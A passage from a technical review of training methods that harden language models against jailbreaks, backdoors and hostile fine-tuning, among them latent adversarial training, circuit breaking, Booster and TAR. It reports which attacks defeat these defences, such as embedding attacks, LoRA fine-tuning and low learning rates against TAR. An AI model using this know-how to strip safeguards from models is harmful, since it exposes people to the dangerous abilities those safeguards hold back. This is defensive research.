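Adding embedding and latent attacks took nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training alone. That was modest compared with R2D2, which took 6,558 times as many when Sheshadri and colleagues used it as a hardening stage for Llama 2.

Targeted LAT can also remove backdoors without knowledge of their triggers. In tests on five models with planted backdoors, DPO did little by itself, but DPO with LAT worked on all five. This is probably the best evidence that training against attacks on activations can address failures that developers can't find with prompts.

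### Circuit breaking

Zou and colleagues drop the inner search, so circuit breaking isn't adversarial training in the strict sense. They reason that many prompts can lead to the same harmful output, but the model has to pass through similar internal states to produce it. Disrupting those states should therefore prevent the output whatever the prompt.

The method needs two datasets: harmful text, and ordinary text whose internal representations should stay the same. Let *h* be the original model's activations and *h*′ those of the model in training. The loss is

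*c*_s × ReLU(cos(*h*(*x*_s), *h*′(*x*_s))) + *c*_r × ‖*h*(*x*_r) − *h*′(*x*_r)‖

where *x*_s is harmful text and *x*_r is ordinary text. The cosine is 1 when the old and new activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so there is no reward for going past perpendicular. The other term penalizes any change in the activations for ordinary text.

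Training starts with all the weight on disrupting harmful states and ends with equal weight on the two terms. At step *t* of *T*, *c*_s is α(1 − *t*/2*T*) and *c*_r is α*t*/2*T*. A well-aligned model refuses harmful requests, so it might never enter the states that the method targets. Zou and colleagues therefore delete some of the requests from the training data and keep only their harmful answers.

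Two instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, were trained with circuit breaking for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one GPU. The average attack success rate over ten test conditions fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3. On Llama 3, the success rate of GCG fell from 44.5% to 2.5%, and that of attacks that supply the opening of the model's reply fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. These figures can't be used to rank circuit breaking against LAT, because the original Llama 3 model had much lower attack success rates in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests.

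Adversarial training barely changed Llama 3's MT-Bench score, which went from 8.05 to 8.00, but it raised refusals of harmless requests from 2.2% to 6.2%. When trained on one category of harm at a time, the model was safest on that category, and training on narrow categories such as cybercrime generalized less well than training on broad ones. So the method seems to generalize better to new attacks than to new kinds of harm.

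Detecting harmful states worked nearly as well as circuit breaking in some tests. A small classifier that read Llama 3's activations and stopped harmful responses cut the average attack success rate over five test conditions from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breaking. The attackers didn't know about the classifier, so this was an easier test. A company that hosts its own model could use such a classifier, but anyone running an open-weight model could remove it.

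Zou and colleagues also reported that attacks that directly optimize the input embeddings succeeded only 9.6% of the time against Llama 3 with circuit breaking. A month later, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% success rate against circuit-breaker models with a few changes to that kind of attack. Zou and colleagues call embedding attacks unrealistically strong, which is reasonable for a model behind a text interface, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run one.

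### Adversarial prompts in the main alignment data

A simpler option is to collect many jailbreaks in advance and include them in the alignment data. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) extracted about 5,700 distinct jailbreak tactics from records of real conversations, then used language models to combine them into new prompts. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 prompts with responses. It includes direct harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests that resemble each of those.

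The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples and 200,000 from WildJailbreak. Their control used Tulu2Mix, an existing instruction dataset with some refusals. On held-out WildJailbreak prompts, which closely resemble the training data, attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the control. On human-written "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks from a separate source, the success rates were 14.0% and 49.7%. The model trained with WildJailbreak also scored slightly higher than the control on two tests of general helpfulness.

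All four kinds of training example mattered. A model trained without the harmless examples refused 54.4% of harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% for a model trained on the full dataset. When the training data contained only direct requests, both harmful and harmless, the attack success rate for disguised harmful requests was 57.5%.

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, used this approach at a larger scale. Its instruction data had about 939,000 prompts, of which 50,000 came from WildJailbreak and about 61,000 from other safety datasets. Removing all the safety data lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average on six safety tests from 93.1 to 74.7. Every other score changed by less than two points, so training on the safety data reduced capability very little.

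Later alignment steps undid some of this. The same safety average fell from 93.1 after supervised fine-tuning to 87.2 after preference training and 85.5 after reinforcement learning, although the preference data also drew on WildJailbreak. Hardening the model last would avoid that loss, at least until someone else fine-tuned it.

Training on a fixed set of jailbreaks also provides limited protection against optimized ones. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, trained three small models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on the full Tulu 3 instruction data. GCG still succeeded 47.7% of the time against the Qwen model, 38% against Llama and 48% against Olmo. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe responses, which lowered the rates to 37%, 30% and 41%. Removing the same share based on a language model's reading of the examples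 made almost no difference. A model's safety after alignment apparently depends partly on examples with no obvious connection to safety, such as arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to run code, though Reddy and colleagues haven't shown that those particular examples make the model less safe.

Developers can also search for new attacks during alignment. *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (2025) describes preference training with an attacker that keeps adapting. The attacker's prompts became more varied, whereas an attacker without this training mostly restated the original request. Developers can therefore decide when to do adversarial training separately from whether to search for new attacks during it. R2D2 searches during alignment, LAT searches afterwards, and WildJailbreak uses prompts prepared in advance.

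This makes the published results a poor guide to when adversarial training should happen. A fair test would train on the same adversarial prompts, with the same number of updates, once during alignment and once after it. A limited search found no such experiment from 2025 or 2026. The closest result is from *Alignment Pretraining*, which added synthetic text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems at different points in base-model training. Adding the text during the last 9% or the final 1% of training changed the base models' misalignment rates more than spreading it throughout. That slightly favours late training, but the text didn't consist of adversarial prompts, and it was all added before post-training.

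### From prompts to weights

In all the objectives above, the inner search varies the prompt or the activations and holds the weights θ fixed, whereas a fine-tuning attacker changes θ. For example, a model might have one weight *w* and refuse whenever *w* × *a* is below 1, where *a* is an activation that prompts can move anywhere between 0 and 1. With *w* = 0.9, no prompt can make the model comply. If fine-tuning raises *w* to 1.2, every prompt with *a* above 0.83 succeeds. A model that starts at *w* = 0.1 would be much harder to break this way than one that starts at 0.9, but a test using only prompts would give both a perfect score.

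LAT comes closer to defending against fine-tuning, because changes to the weights affect the output through the activations. A model that withstands activation shifts of size ε should withstand weight changes that cause smaller shifts of the same kind. But an attacker can keep training until the shifts are larger than ε, and can affect layers and token positions that LAT never perturbed. Circuit breaking has no explicit protection against further training either, and since it takes only 150 training steps to apply, an attacker might not need many more to undo it.

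Fine-tuning, quantization and merging with other models all change a model's weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that there is still no reliable way to certify that a model will stay aligned after such changes.

Mazeika and colleagues tested R2D2 against attacks on the input, and Zou and colleagues tested circuit breaking against attacks on inputs and activations. Only Sheshadri and colleagues tested fine-tuning, and only on models that had undergone unlearning (training meant to remove knowledge), not on their jailbreak-resistant ones. One of these models was Zephyr-7B, which originally answered 62.5% of questions about potentially dangerous biology correctly, where guessing would give 25%. They applied a common unlearning method called RMU, with and without LAT, then retrained each version for up to 20 steps on the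 same two examples. Accuracy returned to 50.3% with RMU alone and 43.0% with RMU plus LAT, but the standard errors were 5.8 and 7.4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Across two unlearning methods and two subjects, retraining recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it. LAT probably slows relearning a little, but a model that regains more than half of its lost performance from two examples has very little tamper resistance.

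## Does training against noise help, during alignment or after it?

Since fine-tuning changes a model's weights, one possible defence changes them at random during training and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. This seems to help a little against random damage, but it is less promising against fine-tuning because an attacker's changes aren't random. Methods that perturb the model in deliberately harmful directions look better, and their inventors built them into the alignment run.

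### How much random changes weaken refusals

Besides quantizing Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues tested the effects of adding Gaussian noise to its weights or its hidden activations. The mildest weight noise raised the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench from 10.7% to 14.7% and lowered average accuracy on ordinary tasks from 67.8% to 64.9%. The strongest weight noise raised ASR to 16.7% and lowered accuracy to 59.9%. Activation noise did more harm. With a standard deviation one-tenth of the activations' own, it raised ASR to 25.7% and lowered accuracy to 56.9%.

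Beyond that, the results depend mostly on the judge. At a slightly higher level of activation noise, ASR was 23.3% according to HarmBench's classifier and 62.7% according to another classifier, Llama Guard 3. In an extreme case, Qwen2-7B-Instruct with both weights and activations at 4 bits, ASR was 0% according to HarmBench's classifier and 100% according to a search for refusal phrases. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, had risen from 7.6 to over 3,200, so it was probably writing nonsense.

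Alignment therefore survives small random changes to the weights fairly well. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) reports the same for four open models, which stayed safe within a "safety basin" around their aligned weights and abruptly became unsafe outside it.

The effect of quantization is harder to predict. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points even though a standard measure of text quality improved or dropped by less than two points. But when Liu and colleagues quantized only the weights of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the model became slightly safer, with ASR falling from 29.7% to 27.7%.

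Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested whether quantization acts like random noise of the same size. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original (34.8% versus 45.0%). A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B became less safe on a different test, in which the experimenter supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. When Kaya shuffled the rounding errors or replaced them with Gaussian noise of equal size, the average effect was close to zero in both models. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated effect. The effect therefore depended on the particular pattern of rounding errors, and training against random noise may not prepare a model for it.

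### Zeroth-order refinement

Liu and colleagues' remedy is a short hardening stage. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 100 ordinary steps on 800 safety examples from the circuit-breaking work, then for ten zeroth-order steps. A zeroth-order step doesn't calculate the gradient by backpropagation. It measures the loss *f* at two randomly perturbed settings of the weights θ and compares them:

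*g* = [*f*(θ + β*v*) − *f*(θ − β*v*)] / (2β) × *v*

Here *v* is a random direction drawn from a standard Gaussian and β is a small number. Suppose β is 0.001 and the loss is 0.502 at θ + β*v* and 0.500 at θ − β*v*. The fraction is then 0.002 / 0.002 = 1, so *g* equals *v*, and the update moves the weights along −*v*, towards the lower loss. Averaged over many directions, *g* equals the gradient of a smoothed loss, meaning the average loss in a small neighbourhood of θ.

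The target is what Liu and colleagues call the robustness gap:

Rob(θ) = E[*f*(θ + ρ*v*)] − *f*(θ)

The gap is the average rise in the loss when noise of scale ρ is added to the weights. A model can have a low loss and still have a large gap if the loss rises quickly all around its current weights.

Their theorem gives conditions under which one zeroth-order step is expected to shrink the gap. The loss must be smooth, with limits on how fast it and its gradient can change. Ordinary training must have converged completely, so that the gradient of *f* is zero. The step size η must also satisfy

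η < (1/*h*) × *G*² / (*G*² + 128*d*β²*L*⁴)

where *G* is the length of the smoothed loss's gradient, *d* is the number of weights, and *L* and *h* are the limits on the loss and its gradient. The proof is short. With a zero gradient, a small step changes *f* only by an amount proportional to η². The smoothed loss still has a slope, so the step lowers it by an amount proportional to η. For small η the second effect is larger, and the gap shrinks.

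A hundred steps on 800 examples are unlikely to bring the gradient to zero, and the theorem doesn't show how much the gap shrinks. It also gives no special reason to use zeroth-order steps, because the proof requires only an unbiased and not too noisy estimate of the smoothed gradient, which backpropagation at randomly perturbed weights would also provide. Zeroth-order steps do save memory, and the refinement used about a third as much as the ordinary training. But they converge slowly, which is why Liu and colleagues don't use them for the whole of alignment.

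They also tried refining only the most sensitive layers. To find these, they added noise to one layer at a time and recorded how much the safety loss rose, then repeated the test with quantization. They scored each layer by a weighted sum of the two increases. For Llama 3, they chose the four layers with the highest scores.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | After 100 ordinary steps | Plus refinement of all layers | Plus refinement of four sensitive layers |
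|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, undisturbed | 10.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| ASR, 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| ASR, 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 12.3% |
| ASR, strongest weight noise | 16.7% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| ASR, activation noise at one-tenth | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy on ordinary tasks, undisturbed | 67.8% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.6% |

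The ordinary steps account for most of the improvement and nearly all of the loss in capability. Although the method is built on weight noise, refining all layers did not help against it, probably because ten steps hardly changed the model. Under the strongest weight noise, the model's perplexity went from 21.7101 to 21.7099.

The gains against quantization are larger but uncertain. With about 300 prompts, the drop from 9.0% to 6.7% is seven fewer harmful answers. Kaya found that even an 8-bit copy, which is almost identical to the original, changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts without clearly changing the overall rate. The choice of layers also had a suspiciously large effect. When Liu and colleagues used two standard pruning scores to pick the layers instead, the same ten steps raised ASR under 4-bit weights from 9.0% to 11.3% with one score and 13.7% with the other. If ten steps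 can raise the rate that much, a fall of two points is weak evidence of a benefit.

In a control experiment that supports the method, Liu and colleagues compared 110 ordinary steps with 100 ordinary steps followed by ten zeroth-order steps, and the second had a lower average ASR under every disturbance. On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, refinement lowered ASR from 8.7% to 7.7% under 4-bit weights and from 13.9% to 11.7% under the strongest activation noise, but made little difference under weight noise. They didn't test the refined models against fine-tuning.

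### Random steps and steep steps

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that robustness to noise carries over to fine-tuning. Near a minimum, the loss is roughly quadratic:

*f*(θ + *u*) ≈ *f*(θ) + ½ *u*ᵀ*Hu*

where *u* is the change in the weights and *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures. Put in *u* = ρ*v* and average over random *v*. The cross terms cancel, leaving only the diagonal of *H*, so

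Rob(θ) ≈ (ρ²/2) × tr(*H*)

The trace, tr(*H*), is the sum of the curvatures over all directions. With ρ = 0.1, a trace of 200 gives a gap of 0.005 × 200 = 1.0, and a trace of 20 gives 0.1. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (2025) shows that zeroth-order steps lower the trace, at least over 100,000 steps on a test problem with no more than a few hundred variables.

The trace does not measure how the curvature is spread across directions. In two imaginary models with 10,000 weights each, noise with ρ = 0.1 moves the weights a distance of about 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. Model A has a trace of 200, spread evenly over all directions. Model B has a trace of only 20, but half of it is in one direction.

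| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian | 200 | 20 |
| Largest curvature in any direction | 0.02 | 10 |
| Average rise in loss from a random step of length 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Rise in loss from a step of length 10 in the steepest direction | 1.0 | 500 |

Model B is ten times as robust to noise as model A, but a chosen step does 500 times as much damage to B as to A. A step of length 0.14 in B's steepest direction does as much damage as a random step of length 10 does on average. Random noise rarely lines up with that direction because it is one among 10,000, but gradient descent on harmful examples tends to move along such directions. In general, a step in the steepest direction does *d* × λ_max / tr(*H*) times the average damage of a random step of the same length, where λ_max is the largest curvature. A real loss wouldn't stay quadratic over such distances, but real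 models have billions of weights, which could make the ratio much larger.

Experiments show the same contrast. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved several models' weights by equal distances in random directions and in the worst direction they could find. Abilities barely changed at first along random directions but collapsed almost immediately along the worst one. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful examples for ten steps and moved its weights along the direction that training had taken. Safety collapsed quickly, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up about as well as along a random direction. *AsFT* (2025) similarly found that Llama-2-7B tolerated much larger changes along the direction of its alignment training than along harmful directions.

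Robustness to noise does give some guarantee against fine-tuning. If a model keeps an average safety score *p* under weight noise of standard deviation σ, Chen and colleagues show that after fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance *D*, its average score under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *D*/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They estimate *p* ≥ 0.9 at σ = 0.003 for Qwen2.5-7B. The guarantee then falls to 0.5 once *D* reaches 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.004. Noise of that size moves 7 billion weights a distance of about 250, some 65,000 times as far. Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose, and at this scale it is practically empty.

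The evidence for noise is stronger when the later training is harmless. Chen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights of a 127-million-parameter GPT-2 model during pretraining, then fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions. It lost less of its earlier ability than models pretrained with a standard optimizer or with one that guards against worst-case perturbations. This method builds in robustness from the start of training, but the test measured general ability, not refusals.

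### Perturbing the model during alignment

Vaccine, T-Vaccine and Booster all choose their perturbations by gradient and apply them while a base model is learning to refuse. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, noticed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts a model's internal activations for the very prompts it was aligned on. Their objective prepares the model for that shift:

min_*w* max_ε (1/*N*) Σ L(*x*, *y*; *w*, ε), subject to ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

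where *w* is the weights, *x* a harmful request, *y* a safe answer, and ε a set of changes to the activations of every layer. This is very close to latent adversarial training, but it needs only one pass to find the attack. For layer *l*, with activations *e*_*l*, the change is ρ × ∇_*e*_*l* L, divided by the length of the gradient over all layers together. A second pass adds these changes and updates the weights, which doubles the training time.

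Huang, Hu and Liu also tried random Gaussian perturbation instead of gradient-based perturbation. With random noise, the fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 53.6% of harmful requests and scored 69.6% on its new task. With gradient-based perturbation, the figures were 46.2% and 92.8%. Stronger random noise cut unsafe answers to 16.6%, but task accuracy fell to 46.6%, worse than guessing on a task with two possible answers. This is direct evidence that gradient-based perturbations protect better than random ones for the same loss of capability.

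T-Vaccine perturbs fewer layers. In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that 14.6% of answers were unsafe after an attack when they perturbed about the first 20 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, compared with 23.8% when they perturbed all 32. T-Vaccine measures how strongly each layer's activations affect the loss on harmful answers, *s*_*l* = ‖∇_*e*_*l* L_harmful‖, and picks layer *l* with probability *s*_*l* / Σ*s*. At each step it perturbs and trains eight sampled layers and freezes the others, which cuts peak memory from 34 to 23 gigabytes. The last ten layers had the smallest gradients. But three of the four layers that zeroth-order refinement selected in Llama 3 are among its last ten, so the two methods may identify different layers as safety-critical.

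Booster perturbs the weights instead of the activations. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, use this objective:

min_*w* *f*(*w*) + λ × [*h*(*w*) − *h*(*w* − α∇*h*(*w*)/‖∇*h*(*w*)‖)]

Here *f* is the loss on safe answers and *h* is the loss on harmful ones. The bracket is the drop in harmful loss after one simulated fine-tuning attack step of length α. If the step lowers the harmful loss from 2.0 to 1.6 and λ = 5, the penalty is 5 × 0.4 = 2.0. If training flattens the harmful loss so that the same step lowers it only to 1.95, the penalty falls to 0.25.

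For small α, the drop is about α times the length of the harmful gradient, so Booster flattens the loss in the direction that an attacker would take first. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) derives the same update by searching directly for a region where the harmful loss is flat, but adjusts λ at every step. Under attack, Booster's harmful loss fell more slowly than that of an ordinarily aligned model, but it started lower, so the flattening doesn't make harmful answers less likely to begin with.

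All three teams aligned Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews to classify as positive or negative, plus some harmful examples. The table gives the share of unsafe answers to new harmful requests.

| Experiment | Alignment method | No harmful data | 5% harmful | 10% harmful | 20% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vaccine* | Ordinary | 48.6% | 52.6% | 55.2% | 60.0% |
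| | Vaccine | 42.4% | 42.8% | 48.2% | 56.6% |
| *Targeted Vaccine* | Ordinary | 1.0% | 14.4% | 30.9% | 71.9% |
| | Vaccine | 1.2% | 9.2% | 23.8% | 45.7% |
| | T-Vaccine | 0.8% | 4.4% | 15.0% | 30.3% |
| *Booster* | Ordinary | 1.3% | 21.9% | 33.7% | 61.7% |
| | Vaccine | 1.3% | 12.1% | 28.3% | 55.2% |
| | Booster | 1.9% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 25.5% |

The first experiment is hard to interpret because alignment barely worked. Even before fine-tuning, 43.8% of the answers from Vaccine's model were unsafe. In the other two experiments, T-Vaccine and Booster clearly beat ordinary alignment without much loss of accuracy on the new task. Average accuracy on film reviews was 92.0% with T-Vaccine against 94.4% with ordinary alignment, and 93.0% with Booster against 90.4%. The two experiments used different amounts of alignment data, so they don't show which method is better.

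Booster protects less well as the number of fine-tuning examples grows. When 10% of the examples were harmful, 8.3% of answers were unsafe after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and 50.9% after 2,500, compared with 75.3% for ordinary alignment. Flattening the loss near the starting point evidently delays the attack without stopping it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found a similar limit for an optimizer that seeks flat regions during fine-tuning itself, which protected refusals well with 100 examples but much less with 5,000.

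Booster also needs careful settings. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 increased unsafe answers from 8.3% to 72.4%. When the defender had only 20 harmful examples to train on, 54.0% of answers were unsafe, compared with 5.1% with 50 examples. When the later task was general instruction following instead of film reviews, 36.7% of answers were unsafe with Booster, hardly better than the 40.7% with ordinary alignment.

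These tests reflect a fine-tuning service better than an open-weight release, because the simulated customers trained at learning rates 50 to 100 times lower than those used for alignment. Other researchers have since retested Booster and T-Vaccine under harsher conditions.

### The same perturbation at both stages

None of these teams applied the same perturbation both during and after alignment. Liu and colleagues compared random perturbation with more ordinary training, but only after alignment, while Huang, Hu and Liu compared random with chosen perturbation only during alignment. Latent adversarial training and Vaccine perturb activations in much the same way at different stages, but their experiments used different models, data and attacks. Hossain and colleagues applied Booster to an already aligned model but did not do a matching run during alignment.

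The training stage isn't the only possible reason the published results may seem to favour perturbation during alignment. Booster simulates the attack it is meant to resist, while zeroth-order refinement uses random noise. Booster's alignment run also lasted about 10,000 steps, compared with ten for the refinement. A fairer comparison would run Booster for 10,000 steps during alignment and, separately, for 10,000 steps on an already aligned model, then put both models through the same attack.

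## Can a final training stage make a model resist hostile fine-tuning?

A final training stage can slow hostile fine-tuning, and some methods make the attack ruin the model instead of unlocking its harmful abilities. The published results don't show that such a stage can stop an attacker who can change the fine-tuning settings and try again. Booster penalizes a single simulated step of an attack. More ambitious methods simulate dozens of steps, scramble the model's internal representation of harmful text, or tie harmful abilities to useful ones so that an attacker can't gain the harmful abilities without losing the useful ones.

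### Flatness and step size

Suppose a model has one weight *w*, and its loss on harmful examples is ½*kw*², where *k* is the curvature. The attacker wants to reach *w* = 0. A gradient step of size η changes *w* to *w* − η*kw* = (1 − η*k*)*w*, so each step multiplies this loss by (1 − η*k*)².

| Curvature *k* | Step size η | Harmful loss left after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 82% |
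| 0.1 | 1 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0% |

Flattening the loss by a factor of ten forces the attacker to take 105 steps instead of 10 if the step size stays the same. But the attacker can cancel the defence by taking steps ten times as large, and at a step size of η = 10, one step is enough.

Real models have many weights, and large steps can ruin the model. If its general ability depends on another weight with curvature 1, training that weight becomes unstable once η exceeds 2. The attacker can still use η = 1, which works against a harmful curvature of 0.1 but leaves 98% of the harmful loss after ten steps when the curvature is 0.001. So a defence could work by making harmful directions extremely flat while useful ones stay steep. But common optimizers such as AdamW adjust the step for each weight separately, which weakens this protection.

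### Simulating the attack

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) trains a model to be safe after an attack, not just before it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, use this objective:

min_θ λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the set of weights that results from fine-tuning θ on harmful data, and the average runs over several kinds of attack. The tamper-resistance loss L_TR measures how unsafe the model is at those weights. The retain loss preserves ordinary abilities:

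L_retain(θ) = E[L_LM(θ, *x*) + ‖*h*_θ(*x*) − *h*_0(*x*)‖²]

where *x* is ordinary text, L_LM is the usual next-token loss, and *h*_θ and *h*_0 are the model's activations now and before this training began.

The procedure has two stages. The first installs an ordinary safeguard that needn't be robust. To suppress hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues pushed the activations for hazardous text towards fixed random vectors, one for each token. The second stage repeats a loop:

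1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps.
2. At intervals along the way, measure L_TR and its gradient on separate data.
3. Go back to the original weights and update them with those gradients and the gradient of the retain loss.

For hazardous knowledge, they ran this loop 750 times, or about 48,000 simulated attack steps, on eight A100 GPUs.

Tamirisa and colleagues chose L_TR to maximize the entropy of the model's predictions, which is highest when every token is equally likely. This kept the attacker's loss high along the whole simulated path. When L_TR instead maximized the attacker's own loss, the model learned to produce a huge loss for the first few steps of the attack and a low one afterwards. For refusals, they used the DPO loss, so that the attacked model would still prefer refusing to complying.

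An exact gradient accounts for how changing the starting weights alters every later step of the attack. TAR uses a first-order approximation that ignores this. It writes the attacked weights as θ + Δ, treats Δ as a constant, and applies the gradient measured at θ + Δ directly to θ. In the one-weight example, 64 attack steps multiply the starting weight by (1 − η*k*)^64, and the exact gradient contains the same factor. With η = 0.1, the factor is 0.001 for *k* = 1 and 0.53 for *k* = 0.1. The approximation replaces both with 1, so it greatly overstates the starting weight's effect when the attack converges quickly and is more accurate once the loss is flat. The update still has the right direction in this example, but it may not in a model with billions of weights.

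Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Guessing would score 25% on these questions. They ran 26 attacks on the biology safeguard and 24 each on the chemistry and cybersecurity safeguards. Each attack ran for 500 steps, usually with 64 examples per batch.

| Subject | Undefended model | RMU, before and after attacks | TAR, before and after attacks | Other knowledge, undefended and TAR |
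|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

TAR resists hostile fine-tuning far better than RMU, the standard unlearning method, but it lowers scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points, a heavy loss for a model meant to attract users. Much of the loss comes from the first stage, which alone lowered general knowledge from 67.3% to 59.7% in the biology experiment. Developers can recover some of the loss by accepting less robustness. Reducing λ_TR from 4 to 1 raised general knowledge from 54.7% to 62.5%, but it also raised accuracy on hazardous biology after the attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%.

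Individual attacks also differed widely from the averages. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% or lower, but six raised it above 50%, and the most successful reached 68%, close to the undefended model's 70.5%. Those six updated the weights differently from the simulated attacks. Two used parameter-efficient fine-tuning (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Two others used a learning rate one tenth of the lowest in the simulations. In the quadratic example, smaller steps never help the attacker, so TAR must be doing something other than flattening the loss evenly. It seems to obstruct fine-tuning along the paths the simulated attacks took.

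Another experiment supports this reading. Attacks that mixed harmless and hazardous training phases brought an earlier version of TAR to 58.7% accuracy in biology. Adding a similar attack to the simulations cut that to 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues take this as a sign that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. Developers can do this before release, but they can't patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

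Tamirisa and colleagues also found that lengthening the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64 kept the attacker's loss high for longer in a real attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) is also about scaling simulated attacks.

These figures are weaker than the original ones. The 2024 preprint of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* described resistance to "thousands of steps" and reported biology accuracy of 31.3% after 28 attacks, most of which lasted 1,000 steps and some of which lasted 5,000. Other researchers then found that the result depended on the order of the attacker's data. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to a bug that made their tests use only shuffling orders that had also appeared in training. After they fixed it, protection was consistent for 500 steps but varied between runs at 1,000. They also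 found hazardous material in the supposedly harmless instruction data. This had left the model open to certain prompts, so they retrained the models without it.

By the same arithmetic as for Defence B, even a 500-step attack on an 8-billion-parameter model costs less than a dollar in computing. This assumes batches of 64 examples with 256 tokens each, the length of some of the biology data, for a total of about 8 million tokens.

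TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks using 541 harmful conversations, the average jailbreak success rate was 63.9% with TAR (61.7% in the paper's text) and 72.5% for the original Llama 3. Before any attack, TAR had more than doubled the success rate, from 14.7% to 31.4%. It also lowered the MT-Bench conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3. A developer worried about both prompts and fine-tuning would have little reason to use TAR for refusals.

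### Learning to generate attacks

Much of TAR's expense comes from running a new fine-tuning attack for every update. Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, replace that attack with a second neural network. This network reads the model's activations on a harmful prompt and produces a small set of LoRA changes meant to make the model comply. The two networks train in turn. The attacker minimizes

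−log σ(π_adv(*y*_h | *x*) − π_adv(*y*_s | *x*))

where *y*_h is a harmful answer, *y*_s a safe one, σ the sigmoid function, and π_adv the log-probability under the altered model. The defender minimizes the same expression with the answers swapped. It also trains on ordinary tasks, with the attacker's changes removed so that they don't interfere.

Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, fine-tuning each on data that was 20% harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of unsafe outputs afterwards was 5.9% with AntiDote, 8.8% with Booster, 28.5% with TAR and 38.1% with ordinary safety training. For the largest model, Gemma-3-27B, the shares were 9.8%, 13.5%, 33.0% and 44.2%, in the same order. AntiDote didn't reduce accuracy on the fine-tuning task. Llama's accuracy was 92.8% with AntiDote and 90.9% with ordinary safety training.

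AntiDote was tested on a much wider range of models than most methods in this literature, and the small loss of capability is encouraging. But its advantage over Booster is small, and Booster did slightly better on one of the ten models. The fine-tuning data was also 80% harmless, which makes the test more like a contaminated upload to a fine-tuning service than an attack on open weights. Like TAR, AntiDote depends on its simulated attacker, so the model learns to resist the changes that the second network can make, which may not include those that a long fine-tuning run would produce.

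### Scrambling harmful representations

Representation noising, or RepNoise, doesn't simulate an attack. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, argue that fine-tuning restores harmful behaviour quickly because the model's internal representations of harmful text are still intact. They try to destroy those representations with a loss that has three terms:

L = ℓ_stability + α × ℓ_noise − β × ℓ_ascent

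- ℓ_stability is the ordinary next-token loss on harmless text, which preserves the model's abilities.
- ℓ_noise is the distance between the activations for harmful text and random Gaussian noise.
- ℓ_ascent is the next-token loss on harmful answers. The minus sign means that training raises it, making those answers less likely.

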